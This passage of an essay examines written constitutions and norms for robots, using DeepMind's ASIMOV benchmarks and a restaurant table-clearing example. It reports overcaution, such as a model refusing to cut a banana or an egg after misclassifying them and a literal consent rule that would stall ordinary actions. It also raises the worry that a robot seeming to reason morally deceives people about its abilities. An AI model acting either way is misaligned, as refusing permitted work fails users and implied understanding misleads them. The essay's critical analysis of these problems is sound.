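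Under normal conditions, the short rule about a good person did slightly better than a constitution with nearly 300,000 characters of detailed rules. This suggests that the model was already supplying most of the judgement. The constitution's main advantage is that it still works when the model's own values can't be trusted. But it is about as long as a short novel, so it is hard for people to review. Sermanet and colleagues regard human review as one of the main benefits of written rules.

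A model can keep adding exceptions to rules indefinitely, but they don't always bring the rules closer to what people think. Five rounds of amendments raised the average score of one set of 32 rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but a single round lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 69.7%.

The model can also apply a sensible rule badly. In a live demonstration, it objected to cutting a banana because it classified the banana as fragile, and to cutting an egg because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues note that people also disagree about whether an egg is alive. They conclude that interpreting a constitution always requires common sense.

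One of their generated constitutions includes the rule "obtain consent before performing any actions". A robot that followed this literally would have to ask the diners before turning round or picking up a fork. Most people would understand that the rule covers only actions that affect someone, but this limit isn't written down, so the model that reads the rule has to infer it.

Constitutions cover many more situations than Neufeld's supervisor or the institutions of Tomic and colleagues, because they don't require a definition of every term, but nobody can prove what a robot with a constitution will do. The benchmark is mainly about safety and tests whether a model recognises a bad instruction, not whether a robot behaves well, so a robot could pass it and still clear the table too soon.

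Google DeepMind has since released two successors. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, introduced ASIMOV-2.0 in September 2025. It adds video and tests whether models keep within the physical limits of a particular robot's body. The models were worse at interpreting risks from images and video than from text, and had trouble keeping within those limits. Smaller models and those given less time to reason typically did worse. All three weaknesses would matter for a robot that has to detect, within a second or two, that a diner has picked up her fork again.

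The 2026 successor, ASIMOV-Agentic, is closer to the hybrid approach. According to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), the benchmark measures whether a model refuses unsafe actions, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help is part of what Malle and colleagues recommended in 2019. But *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, points out that the benchmark doesn't address what a specific robot may do at a specific site. Many social norms are specific to a site in this way.

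Parada also reports that the new model is better at stopping a robot when someone comes too close. Stopping is a sensible safety rule in a factory. In a full restaurant, where people are always close by, the robot might keep stopping in the aisle, so it would also need a norm about where to stop.

### Should robots reason about norms at all?

Some critics think this whole line of work is a mistake. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argued in 2019 against building robots as moral reasoners. As Arnold and Scheutz report the objection, norms are so ambiguous that robots may handle them badly, and a robot that appears to reason morally may deceive people about abilities it doesn't have.

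The worry about deception is reasonable. If the table-clearing robot tells Lena, "I didn't want to rush you," she may think it understands how it feels to eat alone while everyone watches. She might then trust it to notice when she is upset or unwell, which nobody designed it to do.

Arnold and Scheutz reply that a robot without norms still takes part in social life. It has to take the plates at some moment, and Lena will still think it rude if it takes them too soon. Error and deception are also possible without explicit norms. Arnold and Scheutz add that designers who leave norms out can more easily avoid thinking about values, and that people can criticise a judgement only if they can find it.

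The best reason for explicit norms is that they make a robot's mistakes easier to diagnose. If the robot takes Lena's plate too early, a manager can check whether it wrongly classified her as finished, lacked the norm about waiting, or ranked that norm too low. Each fault has a different remedy. If the robot has only a learned policy, the manager may not be able to find out why it took the plate.

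However, a written norm helps with accountability only if it affects what the robot does. In Neufeld's design, engineers can check this because the supervisor removes the forbidden actions. A model with a constitution can cite a rule for its decision, but this doesn't prove that the rule caused the decision. The model might have reached the same answer without the rule, as Gemini usually did in the ASIMOV tests.

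The reply also doesn't remove the risk of deception, and Arnold and Scheutz accept that a robot may seem more sensitive than it is. Designers could reduce this risk by having the robot state its rule plainly, for example, "I wait until everyone at the table has finished." Lena could then correct the rule if she would rather have the space, and the robot wouldn't be suggesting that it knows how she feels.
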